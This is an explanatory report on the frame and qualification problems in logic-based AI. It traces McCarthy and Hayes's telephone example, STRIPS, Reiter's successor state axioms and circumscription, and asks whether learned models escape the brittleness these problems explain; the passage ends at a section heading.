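# The Frame Problem and the Qualification Problem as Explanations of Brittle AI

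## What the frame and qualification problems are

The frame problem and the qualification problem arise when someone tries to describe actions to a machine precisely enough for it to reason about them. The frame problem is about what an action leaves unchanged, and the qualification problem is about everything that has to be true for the action to work. Both grew out of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to write programs that reason in formal logic, a project that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pursued throughout his career. McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The same paper described "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong", which McCarthy called the qualification problem in 1977.

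The two problems matter outside logic because they offer an explanation of brittleness. A brittle system handles the cases its designers expected but fails abruptly on a case that differs only slightly.

### Three questions about starting a car

Suppose a robot has to start a car in a closed garage, and it decides what to do by reasoning over a stored description of the world. Before it turns the key, it should be able to answer three questions: what will stay the same, what will change besides the engine, and what has to be true for the engine to start?

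When a robot starts a car with a key, nearly everything else stays the same. The car is still blue, the garage still has one window, and the robot's owner still has the same telephone number. Human drivers take this for granted, but a program that reasons in logic can conclude only what its sentences imply, and a sentence about keys and engines implies nothing about paint. The frame problem is how to represent and infer what an action leaves unchanged without stating each non-effect. McCarthy and Hayes used the word *fluent* for a fact or quantity that can change from one situation to the next, such as where the car is or how much petrol it holds. Formally, a fluent is a function that takes a situation, meaning the complete state of the universe at an instant, and returns a value, such as true or false for "it is raining here".

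Actions can also change things indirectly. If a car's engine is running in a garage with the door shut, exhaust gas builds up and makes the garage unsafe. It would be odd to list "poisons the air" among the effects of turning the key, since that depends on the door. The ramification problem is how to infer such indirect effects without listing them all. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) gives a smaller example from a toy world of blocks, where moving a block from the top of another to the table also makes the block underneath clear.

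The qualification problem is the impossibility of listing in advance every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. These preconditions must be true for the action to be possible or to have its intended effect. To start a car, for example, the battery must hold charge, the tank must have fuel and the key must fit. In *The Qualification Problem*, Thielscher retells the stock example of a potato in the tail pipe. Nobody checks for one, but it would stop the engine, as would many other things that nobody has thought of. Even checking would not guarantee that the car starts, because, as Thielscher points out, the pipe might become blocked while the driver walks round to the front door.

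Thielscher also distinguishes two ways an action can go wrong. A robot may be unable to lift a block because the block is stuck to the table, or it may lift the block and then drop it, so that the action takes place without its usual effect. The second failure is harder for a machine without good sensors to handle, because the machine may carry on as if the block had reached its destination.

Some logicians use "qualification problem" more narrowly, only for the task of deducing an action's implicit preconditions from general laws about the domain. Thielscher objects that these are ordinary preconditions, which must be proved for a plan to be correct, whereas McCarthy meant the conditions that a reasoner takes for granted. McCarthy's sense is the one that bears on brittleness, because a reasoner doesn't check the conditions it takes for granted.

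### Why ordinary logic cannot take anything back

The obvious way to solve the frame problem is to write a sentence, called a frame axiom, for each thing that each action does not change, but these axioms soon become too numerous to manage. One would rather write a rule of thumb that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example that moving an object does not change its colour, unless somebody moves it into a pot of paint. The rule of thumb has an open-ended set of exceptions like this one, and classical logic cannot express such a rule because it is monotonic.

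Monotonic means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. If a set of sentences T implies B, then T together with any further sentence A still implies B:

if T ⊨ B, then T ∪ {A} ⊨ B.

This suits mathematics, where a new theorem about prime numbers does not undo the proof of an old one, but it works badly for reasoning about cars. A program given the rule that a car with fuel, a charged battery and the right key will start concludes that a particular car meeting those conditions will start. If the program is then told that a potato is blocking the tail pipe, it cannot withdraw that conclusion. If it also has the rule that a car with a blocked tail pipe does not start, it derives both that the car will start and that it will not, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

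If the designer tries to solve this by adding "and there is no potato in the tail pipe" to the original rule, the program can't conclude anything from the rule until it has inspected the tail pipe. Every other condition the designer adds also has to be checked, so with a long enough rule, the robot never leaves the garage.

People deal with this by jumping to conclusions, and they are generally right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the example of a trip to the airport. An earthquake, a meteor strike or a road accident could wreck the plan, but a sensible traveller ignores the first two and often the third. The traveller's conclusion that the plan will work is a default, which a reasoner draws in the absence of contrary information and withdraws when such information arrives. Logics that allow defaults are called nonmonotonic.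 Researchers have built several since about 1980, including McCarthy's circumscription, in which a reasoner assumes that as few things are abnormal as the stated facts allow. In theory, defaults address both problems, because a reasoner can assume by default that a fluent keeps its value and that an action's unlikely obstacles are absent.

How safe a default is depends on the setting. If a flight database holds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, it returns "no" when asked whether there is one, and that answer is sound as long as the database is complete. A setting like this, where someone can state all the relevant objects, actions and conditions in advance, is called a closed world, and any other setting is an open world. Shakey, an early robot that pushed blocks around and planned its own moves, worked in a closed world. Thielscher describes the qualification problem as the obstacle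 researchers met when they tried to extend Shakey's success to open worlds.

### Which frame problem is solved

Writers use "frame problem" for two different problems. The narrow one is the logical problem above, how to state concisely what an action does not change. The wide one, which this report calls the relevance problem, is how a reasoner determines what bears on a decision without examining everything it knows. Philosophers adopted the name for the wide problem in the late 1970s and 1980s, and writers have confused the two ever since. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) credits McCarthy and Hayes with the problem of picking out relevant information in a complex environment. But the section headed "The Frame Problem" in their 1969 paper is about the narrow problem. In its example, the logic needs an extra premise to prove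 that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

The distinction matters because researchers have made far more progress on the narrow problem than on relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved" and considers several solutions adequate for research in logic-based AI. The entry was last revised in substance in February 2016, and an earlier edition gave the same verdict. The current entry still treats relevance as a threat to the view that the mind is a machine that draws inferences from sentences.

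Not everyone accepts even the narrow claim. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, quotes a 1996 opinion that every proposed solution had failed in at least one respect. Some of this disagreement is about standards. The encyclopedia's entry says a full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects and continuous change, among other things, so people who agree on the facts can still differ over whether a solution that is adequate for research counts as complete. "Largely solved" seems a fair description for closed worlds.

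A solution to the narrow frame problem only takes a correct description of what an action does and derives what the action leaves unchanged. It does not supply that description or predict whether the action will succeed. A robot with a perfect solution could still turn the key and fail to start the car because there is a potato in the tail pipe.

### From a finite list to a brittle program

The qualification problem makes a program brittle when the outcome depends on a condition the program does not represent. Suppose a program predicts whether a car will start by checking k conditions. Two situations can agree on all k but differ on a further condition that the car needs in order to start. The program receives the same input in both, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. If the further condition holds for ninety-nine mornings and fails on the hundredth, the program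 is right ninety-nine times and then wrong. Its confidence does not drop on the hundredth morning, because the k conditions it checks have not changed.

Defaults free a program from having to verify every condition, but someone still has to tell it what would count as evidence that a condition has failed. In one of Thielscher's examples, a robot assumes that it can move any block unless something is abnormal, and it drops the assumption when it learns that a block is glued to the table. It can do so only because Thielscher has also written a sentence stating that glue makes a block immovable. Without that sentence, the robot could learn that the block is glued and still plan to move it.

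The history of early AI fits this picture, though not perfectly. Gryz recounts how programs did well at proving theorems and playing checkers, which required no knowledge from outside the domain, but failed at open-ended tasks such as shopping for groceries. He also gives a second cause of failure, unrelated to missing conditions. Many methods that worked in "microworlds", domains with few objects and few possible actions, needed impossibly long searches once the number of objects grew. A program that takes too long to finish has failed, but it is not brittle in the sense used here. To attribute a program's failure outside the laboratory to the qualification problem, one has to find the condition that nobody wrote down.

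### What might change when a system learns

The discussion so far concerns programs whose rules people write by hand. Most current AI systems are learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data. A language model is a learned model fitted to enormous quantities of text so that it can continue a passage, answer a question or, when connected to other software, carry out a task. Nobody gives such a system a list of preconditions for starting a car, so the qualification problem may have gone away, or it may only have become harder to see.

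Researchers cannot simply open the model and read its list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI notes that there is no obvious way to characterise the products of machine learning at the level of concepts and statements. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from behaviour, especially the pattern of errors. Three outcomes are possible, and each should produce a different pattern. The labels and tests that follow are this report's own way of ordering the evidence, not an established scheme.

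Learning may have *dissolved* the problem by removing the need for a list of conditions. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) expresses the hope that systems will learn preconditions through trial and error and use probabilities to handle the remaining uncertainty. This hope has some support. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching a probability to every sentence but rejected the idea, partly because the necessary numbers "are not ordinarily available". Data now supply many of these numbers. A model that has learned some mechanics can also work out that an engine with a blocked exhaust will not run, even if it has never encountered the example of a potato in the tailpipe. If learning has dissolved the problem, a model should do about as well on a task that depends on an unstated condition as on an equally hard task that states every condition.

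Alternatively, learning may have relocated the problem into the training data, where a finite sample of experience replaces the finite list. A system learns a precondition by trial and error only when the precondition fails, and most preconditions almost never fail. Suppose an obstacle turns up in one car start out of 100,000. The chance that a record of 100,000 independent starts contains no example of it is about 37 percent, and doubling the record lowers that to about 14 percent. More data helps with any one obstacle, but there are always rarer ones. Text has a different kind of gap. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) points out that much common sense comes from handling the physical world and is never fully written down. If the problem has been relocated, models should fail where data are thin, and their failure rate should fall slowly as data grow. Whether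 the evidence favours relocation or dissolution depends mostly on how far models generalise to obstacles that are not in their data.

The remaining possibility is that learning has hidden the problem, so that the model gives right answers without tracking the conditions that make them right. One test is to remove a condition that the answer should depend on and see whether the answer changes. For example, a model may correctly answer "no" when asked whether a car will start with a potato in its tail pipe, but only because it has met this famous example many times. If it still answers "no" when the potato is on the passenger seat, it was responding to the word "potato" rather than to the state of the tail pipe.

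Classifying real errors takes some care. Wu and Liu tested language models on toy planning problems and found that the models sometimes invented extra preconditions and declared a possible action impossible. They relate this to the qualification problem, the impossibility of listing all of an action's preconditions. But their prompt stated every precondition, so the models were failing to use a complete list. Such an error is evidence against a model's competence in a closed world and shows rather little about open ones.

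The tests also depend on one another. A model that gets the right answers by habit makes few errors around unstated conditions, and an error count alone can't distinguish it from a model for which the problem has dissolved. Only changing the condition and asking again can distinguish them, so a high score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence that the problem has dissolved.

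## A telephone call in logic: how the frame problem arose and how it was solved for closed worlds

The frame problem first came up in a proof about a telephone call. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, from sentences in its memory, that a plan will achieve its goal. One of their examples was a plan to start a conversation with someone by looking up the person's number in the telephone book and dialing it. They wrote down the premises that seemed necessary and found that the conclusion didn't follow.

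A better search method would not have helped, because the premises allowed no valid proof. McCarthy and Hayes distinguished between having facts that imply a solution and being clever enough to find it, and their paper was only about the facts. To set search aside, they described a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that doesn't look for plans or proofs. A person presents a proof, and the program checks each step and acts once it accepts the conclusion. Even with a person supplying the proofs, this program could not have made the telephone call.

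### Looking up a number and dialling it

McCarthy and Hayes wrote their premises in the situation calculus, McCarthy's logical language in which each action leads from one situation to another. In a slightly simplified notation, result(a, s) is the situation that follows when action a takes place in situation s. Two effect axioms describe what the caller's actions bring about:

HasBook(s) ∧ Listed(q) → KnowsNumber(q, result(lookup(q), s))

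KnowsNumber(q, s) ∧ HasPhone(s) ∧ AtHome(q, s) → Talking(q, result(dial(q), s))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then". So if the caller has a telephone book and q is listed in it, the caller knows q's number after looking it up. If the caller knows the number and has a telephone, and q is at home, then the two are talking after the caller dials. (The 1969 axioms had no fluent for knowing a number. They equated q's number with the caller's idea of it, which comes to the same thing here.)

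Suppose that in the initial situation, S0, the caller has a book and a telephone, and q is listed and at home. Call the situation after the lookup S1. The lookup axiom gives KnowsNumber(q, S1). But the dialling axiom also requires HasPhone(S1) and AtHome(q, S1), and the premises establish these conditions only for S0. As Schubert (1990) points out in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, the axioms do not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear. If that happened, every premise would still be true, but the call would fail.

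Two frame axioms repair the proof:

HasPhone(s) → HasPhone(result(lookup(q), s))

AtHome(q, s) → AtHome(q, result(lookup(q), s))

A caller who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, and a person at home is still at home after the caller looks up their number. The program can then carry both facts from S0 to S1, apply the dialling axiom and conclude that the two people end up talking. McCarthy and Hayes put the same information into a longer version of the lookup axiom. This worked, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc".

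### Counting the frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that with n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write mn frame axioms, because each action may need one for every fluent it leaves unchanged. For a household robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents, that is up to 20 × 50 = 1,000 axioms. The actual number is a little lower because actions do change some fluents. If each action changes three, there are 60 effects and 940 non-effects. Adding a twenty-first action to the original 20 can require 50 more axioms, and adding a fifty-first fluent instead can require 20 more.

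Proofs also get longer. If the end of a ten-step plan depends on five facts that were true at the start, the program may have to prove that each fact is still true after each step, which takes 50 inferences.

The figure of 1,000 assumes the plainest style of writing. Schubert notes that Kowalski found a shorter style in 1979, which treats fluents as objects and uses a single sentence to cover everything that a given action leaves unchanged. A more awkward problem is that many frame axioms are false outside the laboratory. Schubert observes that in real life the person being called may move while the caller consults the phone book. Similarly, "walking does not change what a robot is holding" is false of a robot that can walk and drop things at the same time.

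### The remedies of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes suggested two remedies, neither fully worked out. One was to declare in advance that a group of fluents belongs to a "frame". The description of an action would then state which of these fluents change, and the program would treat the others as unchanged. They compared this to assignment in ALGOL, a programming language of the time. When a program executes location := kitchen, every other variable keeps its value without the programmer having to write that down.

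Actions can fail, so McCarthy and Hayes wrote the instruction for going from x to y as location := tryfor(y, x), where tryfor returns y if the person gets there and x if something blocks the way. They didn't pursue the idea further, but they noticed a complication: quantities that change independently in some circumstances depend on one another in others.

The other remedy grew out of a separate difficulty with the telephone call. Even when the caller still has the telephone and q is still at home, the plan can go wrong, and McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways:

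- The page with q's number may be missing.
- The caller may be blind.
- Someone may have inked out the number.
- The telephone company may have printed the wrong number.
- q may have got a telephone only recently.
- The telephone system may be out of order.
- q may suddenly be incapacitated.

A designer could add a condition to exclude each of these, but "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish". McCarthy and Hayes proposed writing instead that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation. The program could then conclude that it *probably* will, as long as this is consistent with everything else in its memory. If someone adds that the telephone system is broken and that a broken system prevents conversation, the program no longer draws that conclusion.

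McCarthy and Hayes thought the "normally" operator might also replace many frame axioms, since things normally stay as they are. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". One obstacle they noted is that no algorithm can determine in general whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others. Hayes's 1973 survey, *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, used a common notation to describe the remedies proposed by then. The "normally" operator was an early form of default reasoning, an approach that McCarthy later developed into circumscription. The Yale shooting problem of 1987 exposed a difficulty with default reasoning about what stays the same.

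### STRIPS and the unlisted facts

Nilsson and Fikes (1970) found a quicker solution in *STRIPS*, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between places and pushed boxes. They were reacting to a system by Cordell Green that did all its planning by proving theorems and therefore needed frame axioms, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. If a plan depended on the position of a box, Green's system might have to prove after every movement that the box was still there. In STRIPS, the description of an action names only the relations it affects, and the planner assumes that all others remain valid.

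In the journal version, Fikes and Nilsson's *STRIPS* (1971), each action has a precondition, a delete list of facts that may no longer be true, and an add list of facts that become true. For pushing object k from place m to place n, these are:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

Suppose the robot and box B are at place b, and box C is at place c. To model pushing B from b to d, the planner deletes the two facts that put the robot and B at b and adds two that put them at d. The fact that C is at c remains because nothing deleted it, so the planner doesn't need to reason about C.

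With this method, the rule that things stay the same is built into the program that edits the robot's list of facts, rather than written as a sentence that the robot reasons with. Nilsson and Fikes called this an "extra-logical mechanism". STRIPS still uses a theorem prover, but only to answer questions about one state of the world at a time, such as whether an action's precondition holds.

The method works only if the delete lists are complete, which is harder than it looks. A robot that goes somewhere may also end up facing a new direction, so the "go to" action has to delete any facts about its old direction from the model. Derived facts are even harder to handle. If the planner has inferred from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, it should delete that fact when either box moves. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by treating position as a primitive relation and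 attaching to each derived fact a record of the primitive facts behind it. Before the planner uses a derived fact, it checks that those primitive facts are still in the model.

This protects facts whose dependencies someone has recorded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it has moved too. A robot that updates only the cup's position now has a false belief about the spoon.

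### From effect axioms to successor state axioms

STRIPS left open whether ordinary logic could express the rule that unmentioned facts persist. The rule was hard to express because its set of exceptions was open-ended, but a designer can remove that difficulty by listing every exception.

Andrew Haas proposed doing this in 1987, and Schubert developed the idea. They asked which actions could have changed each fluent, instead of what each action leaves unchanged. If a robot was holding a box and is not holding it now, it must have put the box down or dropped it. Walking is neither of these, so a robot that walks across the room with a box is still holding it afterward. The single rule about holding covers painting, looking up telephone numbers and every other action that isn't putting down or dropping. The program must also be told that actions with different names are different actions,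 or it could not rule out that walking is a way of dropping things.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned this into a general method for deriving such sentences from the effect axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, a set of lecture slides, present the derivation step by step. Take any fluent F and gather all its effect axioms into two:

P(a, s) → F(result(a, s))

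N(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s))

The symbol ¬ means "not". P(a, s) lists the circumstances in which action a makes F true, and N(a, s) lists those in which it makes F false. In Brachman and Levesque's example, F is the fact that an object is broken. P covers exploding a bomb next to the object and dropping it if it is fragile, and N covers repairing it.

Next comes a completeness assumption, which is that P and N include *every* way an action can change F. This adds two more sentences:

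¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s)) → P(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s)) → N(a, s)

If F was false and is now true, one of the listed causes must have made it true, and likewise in the other direction. Together, the four sentences imply what Reiter called a successor state axiom:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or". So a fluent holds after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

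To prove this, first suppose F holds after the action. If F was false before, P must hold by the completeness assumption. If F was true before, N cannot hold, because N would have made F false. Conversely, suppose the right-hand side holds. If P holds, F follows from the effect axiom. If F was true and N does not hold, F cannot have become false, because only N could have made it false. The designer must also ensure that P and N never hold together, since the action would then make F both true and false.

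This argument uses no defaults. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* gives the example that a wall changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it, which classical logic can express. But the logic is still monotonic, so if someone later tells the program that a loud noise can also break a vase, the new fact conflicts with the old axiom about breaking, and someone has to rewrite the axiom.

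### The telephone call with fewer axioms

Suppose that seven kinds of action can occur in the world of the telephone call. The caller can look up a number, dial, hang up, buy a telephone or sell one, and q can leave home or come back. Three of the successor state axioms are:

HasPhone(result(a, s)) ↔ a = buyPhone ∨ (HasPhone(s) ∧ a ≠ sellPhone)

AtHome(q, result(a, s)) ↔ a = comeHome(q) ∨ (AtHome(q, s) ∧ a ≠ leaveHome(q))

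Talking(q, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = dial(q) ∧ KnowsNumber(q, s) ∧ HasPhone(s) ∧ AtHome(q, s)) ∨ (Talking(q, s) ∧ a ≠ hangUp)

Two more cover the remaining fluents. The caller comes to know a number by looking it up in a book that lists it, and never forgets it. Nothing in this world gives the caller a telephone book or takes one away.

The proof that failed in 1969 now works, without a separate axiom that looking up a number leaves the caller with a telephone. The caller still has a telephone in S1 because looking up a number is not the same action as selling a telephone. Nor is it the same action as q leaving home, so q is still there. The caller knows the number, dials it, and talks to q.

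Seven actions and five fluents make 35 action-fluent pairs. Each action changes one fluent, so the other 28 pairs are non-effects and may need up to 28 frame axioms. Five successor state axioms replace both these and the effect axioms. The robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents needs 50 successor state axioms instead of up to 1,000 frame axioms. It also needs one axiom per action to state when the action is possible, which brings the total to 70, plus a general rule that differently named actions are different.

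These axioms are also short, which matters because a few very long axioms would be no improvement on many short ones. Each one mentions only the actions that change its fluent, and if 20 actions change three fluents each, an axiom mentions little more than one action on average. The axioms stay short only if most actions have few effects. Setting off a bomb changes most things in a room, so it would appear in nearly every axiom. Schubert makes a similar argument for his own axioms and concedes that it is "intuitive and empirical", because it rests on how people naturally describe actions.

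A program with a shorter description of the world may still have to do a lot of reasoning. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) accepts that successor state axioms solve the *representational* frame problem of stating what stays the same, but he distinguishes this from the *inferential* problem of deriving those facts. To establish that the caller still has a telephone after a hundred actions, a program may have to apply the axiom for HasPhone a hundred times. STRIPS avoids this work by leaving unaffected facts in place. With the fluent calculus, Thielscher tried to get the same benefit within classical logic. Schubert had already argued that a program using his own axioms could safely adopt the STRIPS strategy, at least in simple worlds where the description of events is complete.

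### What the solution takes for granted

The subtitle of Reiter's paper offers "a simple solution (sometimes)", and the method works only if the designer knows every action that can change each fluent. In the telephone world, the caller can lose a telephone only by selling it, so the axioms prove that nobody has stolen it. A designer can list these actions correctly for a board game or a simulated warehouse, but this is harder even in modest physical settings. Schubert mentions how hard it is to list everything that changes which objects are next to which, since a robot that carries a chair across a room may alter dozens of these relations on the way.

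The method also assumes that nothing happens between the actions in the plan. If S1 is the situation that results from S0 when the caller looks up a number, then looking up the number is all that has happened, and q cannot have gone out for a walk in the meantime. Reiter's group in Toronto built this assumption into the definition of a situation. *Foundations for the Situation Calculus* defines a situation as a history, meaning a finite sequence of actions. McCarthy and Hayes had thought of situations as snapshots of the world, and in a review discussion of the paper in Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence, Hayes complained that Reiter had changed the meaning of the word. Reiter replied that other versions were possible and pointed to one by McCarthy and Tom Costello, in which any number of actions may occur between a situation and its successor.

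The axiom for Talking above contains an easily missed mistake about indirect effects. If q leaves home in the middle of the call, the axiom implies that the two are still talking, because hanging up is the only action it lists as ending a call. This is wrong if the telephone is fixed to the wall. The designer has to notice that leaving home ends the conversation and add "a ≠ leaveHome(q)" to the last bracket. Selling the telephone during the call requires a similar condition. For some kinds of general law, researchers have automated this step with programs that compile the indirect effects into the axioms, though somebody still has to supply the laws.

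Finally, the method treats the known preconditions as sufficient. According to the axiom for Talking, the call succeeds if the caller knows the number and has a telephone and q is at home. But McCarthy and Hayes thought the call might fail because, for example, the page was missing from the book or the telephone system was out of order. In the first case, the axioms still imply that the caller knows the number after looking it up, and in the second, that dialling leads to a conversation. The program would correctly infer that the caller still has a telephone and that q is still at home, but would wrongly infer that the call succeeds.

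Adding a working telephone system as a fourth condition would give the program one more thing to check, like the potato in the tail pipe, but the other obstacles would remain. Reiter's method does not help the designer find them, because it builds P(a, s) from the effect axioms the designer has written. Any condition missing from those axioms is also missing from the result.

McCarthy and Hayes had hoped that one device, the "normally" operator, might deal with both the non-effects and the obstacles. Reiter's solution works for the non-effects because it lists the actions that change a given thing, which are few in a closed world, instead of the things an action leaves unchanged, which are nearly everything. A similar reversal doesn't help with the obstacles, because many things could stop a telephone call and many things have to go right for it to succeed.

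## Crossing a river by boat: the qualification problem and reasoning by default

*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) returned to the obstacles that can spoil a plan, using a boat instead of a telephone. People know roughly that if they get into a boat at one point on the shore, someone propels it to another point and they get out, then they are at the second point. McCarthy objected that this rule is too rigid to be true, because a rowing boat may leak or have no oars. A designer can add conditions about leaks and oars, but a critic can then point out that a passing hawk might drop a cow pat on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy called this difficulty the qualification problem.

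Three years later, McCarthy described rowing boats in more detail in *Circumscription*. The oars and the rowlocks (the brackets that hold them) must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, yet "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated". The potato in the tail pipe is a similar example for cars. It isn't in McCarthy's 1977 paper, though some later papers cite that paper as its source.

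McCarthy also suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. If a reasoner can assume that nothing prevents an action, it might assume in the same way that nothing changes a fluent. He admitted that nobody had fully carried out this reduction.

### A bridge that nobody mentioned

A reasoner can also consider too many conditions. McCarthy illustrated this with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowing boat that seats two. They must all get across, but if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them.

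Saul Amarel, a computer scientist, had found a compact way to represent the puzzle. He described each state with three digits: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and this solution takes eleven crossings:

331 → 220 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

The three digits have only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a program can easily search them all. McCarthy was interested in what justifies the earlier step of going from the English puzzle to the three digits.

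He imagined giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. If the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the exasperated setter reveals the solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

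This solver raises possibilities that the puzzle leaves out because they don't matter, which is the opposite of a brittle program's mistake of overlooking a condition that does. The setter could add that there is no other way to cross and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considered this cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it. He thought the only version that ruled out every such possibility might be Amarel's digits written out in English.

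People who read puzzles assume by convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle and common knowledge imply. This assumption is less safe outside puzzles. Someone who met six real people on a riverbank would assume only tentatively that there was no bridge, and might look for one.

### Circumscription

McCarthy proposed circumscription to make this kind of assumption precise. The idea is that a property belongs only to the things that must have it, given certain facts. Let A be those facts, joined into one sentence, and let P be a property that A mentions. Write A(Φ) for the sentence obtained by putting another property, Φ, wherever P appears in A. The circumscription of P in A is then:

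[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

The symbol ∀x means "for every x". The reasoner may choose any Φ expressible in its language. If Φ fits all the facts that P must fit, and everything with Φ also has P, then the formula implies that only things with Φ have P.

Models, which are ways the world could be if A is true, give another way to state the same idea. A model is minimal in P if no other model agrees with it on everything else while giving P to fewer things. McCarthy proved that the formula holds in every minimal model. Suppose Φ satisfies the left-hand side in a minimal model, but something there has P and lacks Φ. Replacing P with Φ would produce another model of A in which P applies to fewer things, so the first model wasn't minimal.

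The reasoner still has to choose which property to minimise. If it assumes that the only objects near the river are those the puzzle mentions, it correctly concludes that there is no bridge, but also that there are no oars. McCarthy instead wrote the common knowledge about boats as a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The reasoner then minimises the things that prevent crossing, so it can assume that a lack of oars is not a problem without having to prove that there are oars.

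This requires treating "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that can exist. McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike this, and he challenged them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without assuming such a thing.

### A boat with a broken oar

A small example shows how a program can draw a default conclusion and later withdraw it. It uses a property called Ab, for "abnormal". McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, made minimising abnormality the main way of expressing defaults. Suppose a program has three sentences about a boat b:

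Boat(b)

∀x (Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Crosses(x))

∀x (BrokenOar(x) → Ab(x))

The premises are that b is a boat, that a boat can cross if it isn't abnormal, and that a boat with a broken oar is abnormal. In ordinary logic, these premises don't imply that b can cross, because b might be abnormal. The program can still conclude, in three steps, that b can cross.

1. It circumscribes Ab in the third sentence, the only one that states what makes a boat abnormal. For Φ it chooses BrokenOar. Putting BrokenOar in place of Ab gives "a boat with a broken oar has a broken oar", which is trivially true, and the third sentence already states that every boat with a broken oar is abnormal. Both parts of the left-hand side hold, so the program concludes that *only* boats with broken oars are abnormal.
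2. It circumscribes BrokenOar in the reports it has received about oars. There are none, so it can choose a Φ that applies to nothing. It concludes that no boat has a broken oar.
3. It follows that b is not abnormal, and the second sentence implies that b can cross.

Now someone reports BrokenOar(b). The third sentence then implies that b is abnormal, so in step 2 the smallest Φ that fits the facts applies to b alone, where before it applied to nothing. The program can no longer use the second sentence to conclude that b crosses, so it withdraws that conclusion without anyone changing the original three sentences. It doesn't conclude that b *can't* cross, which would take a further sentence.

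Suppose the report is instead that a rowlock is missing. The program has no sentence connecting rowlocks with abnormality, so it completes all three steps as before and concludes that the boat can cross, even though its facts include the missing rowlock.

Circumscription doesn't always give a single answer. If someone reports that one of two boats is abnormal without saying which, there are two kinds of minimal model, one for each boat. The program can conclude that only one boat is abnormal, but not that either particular boat will cross. This caution is sensible here, but in other cases, such as the Yale shooting problem, some minimal models are ones that nobody intended.

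### An oar on each bank

A person who understands the river puzzle can cope with many changes to it. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, first presented in 1998, McCarthy (2003) described about 20 variations, each stated in a sentence or two of English. He called a representation elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is convenient to modify for new facts or changed circumstances. Ideally, one adds a sentence without changing the existing ones.

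In one variation, there is an oar on each bank. One person can cross with a single oar, but a boat carrying two people needs both. People soon see that a cannibal can cross alone, fetch the second oar and bring it back, which reduces the problem to the original puzzle. But Amarel's three digits don't record where the oars are, so someone has to redesign both the states and the moves. The digits also depend on the easily missed assumption that missionaries neither appear nor vanish during a crossing, because a program that uses them calculates the number of missionaries on the far bank by subtracting the first digit from three.

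The situation calculus works better here, because McCarthy could add a sentence stating that a crossing is abnormal if the people in the boat outnumber the oars. He conceded that this looked "a bit ad hoc", and another of his variations shows why. Allowing the boat to hold three people also takes one new sentence, but combined with the sentence about oars, it implies that three people need three oars. Each addition works separately, but someone has to rewrite the sentence about oars before they work together.

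McCarthy also wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross, but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can. McCarthy understood the changed puzzle but got the answer wrong. A reasoner can likewise be elaboration tolerant, meaning that it can take in such a change, and still fail to find the solution.

McCarthy thought that any good solution to the qualification problem should tolerate added preconditions, but he did not know how to write a situation calculus version of the puzzle that tolerated even most of his variations. He expected to use some form of circumscription, though he said this "still leaves open what is to be circumscribed". He thought English handled the variations much better because readers combine it with background knowledge. Researchers have since tried variations of the puzzle on language models.

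### Is the list really endless?

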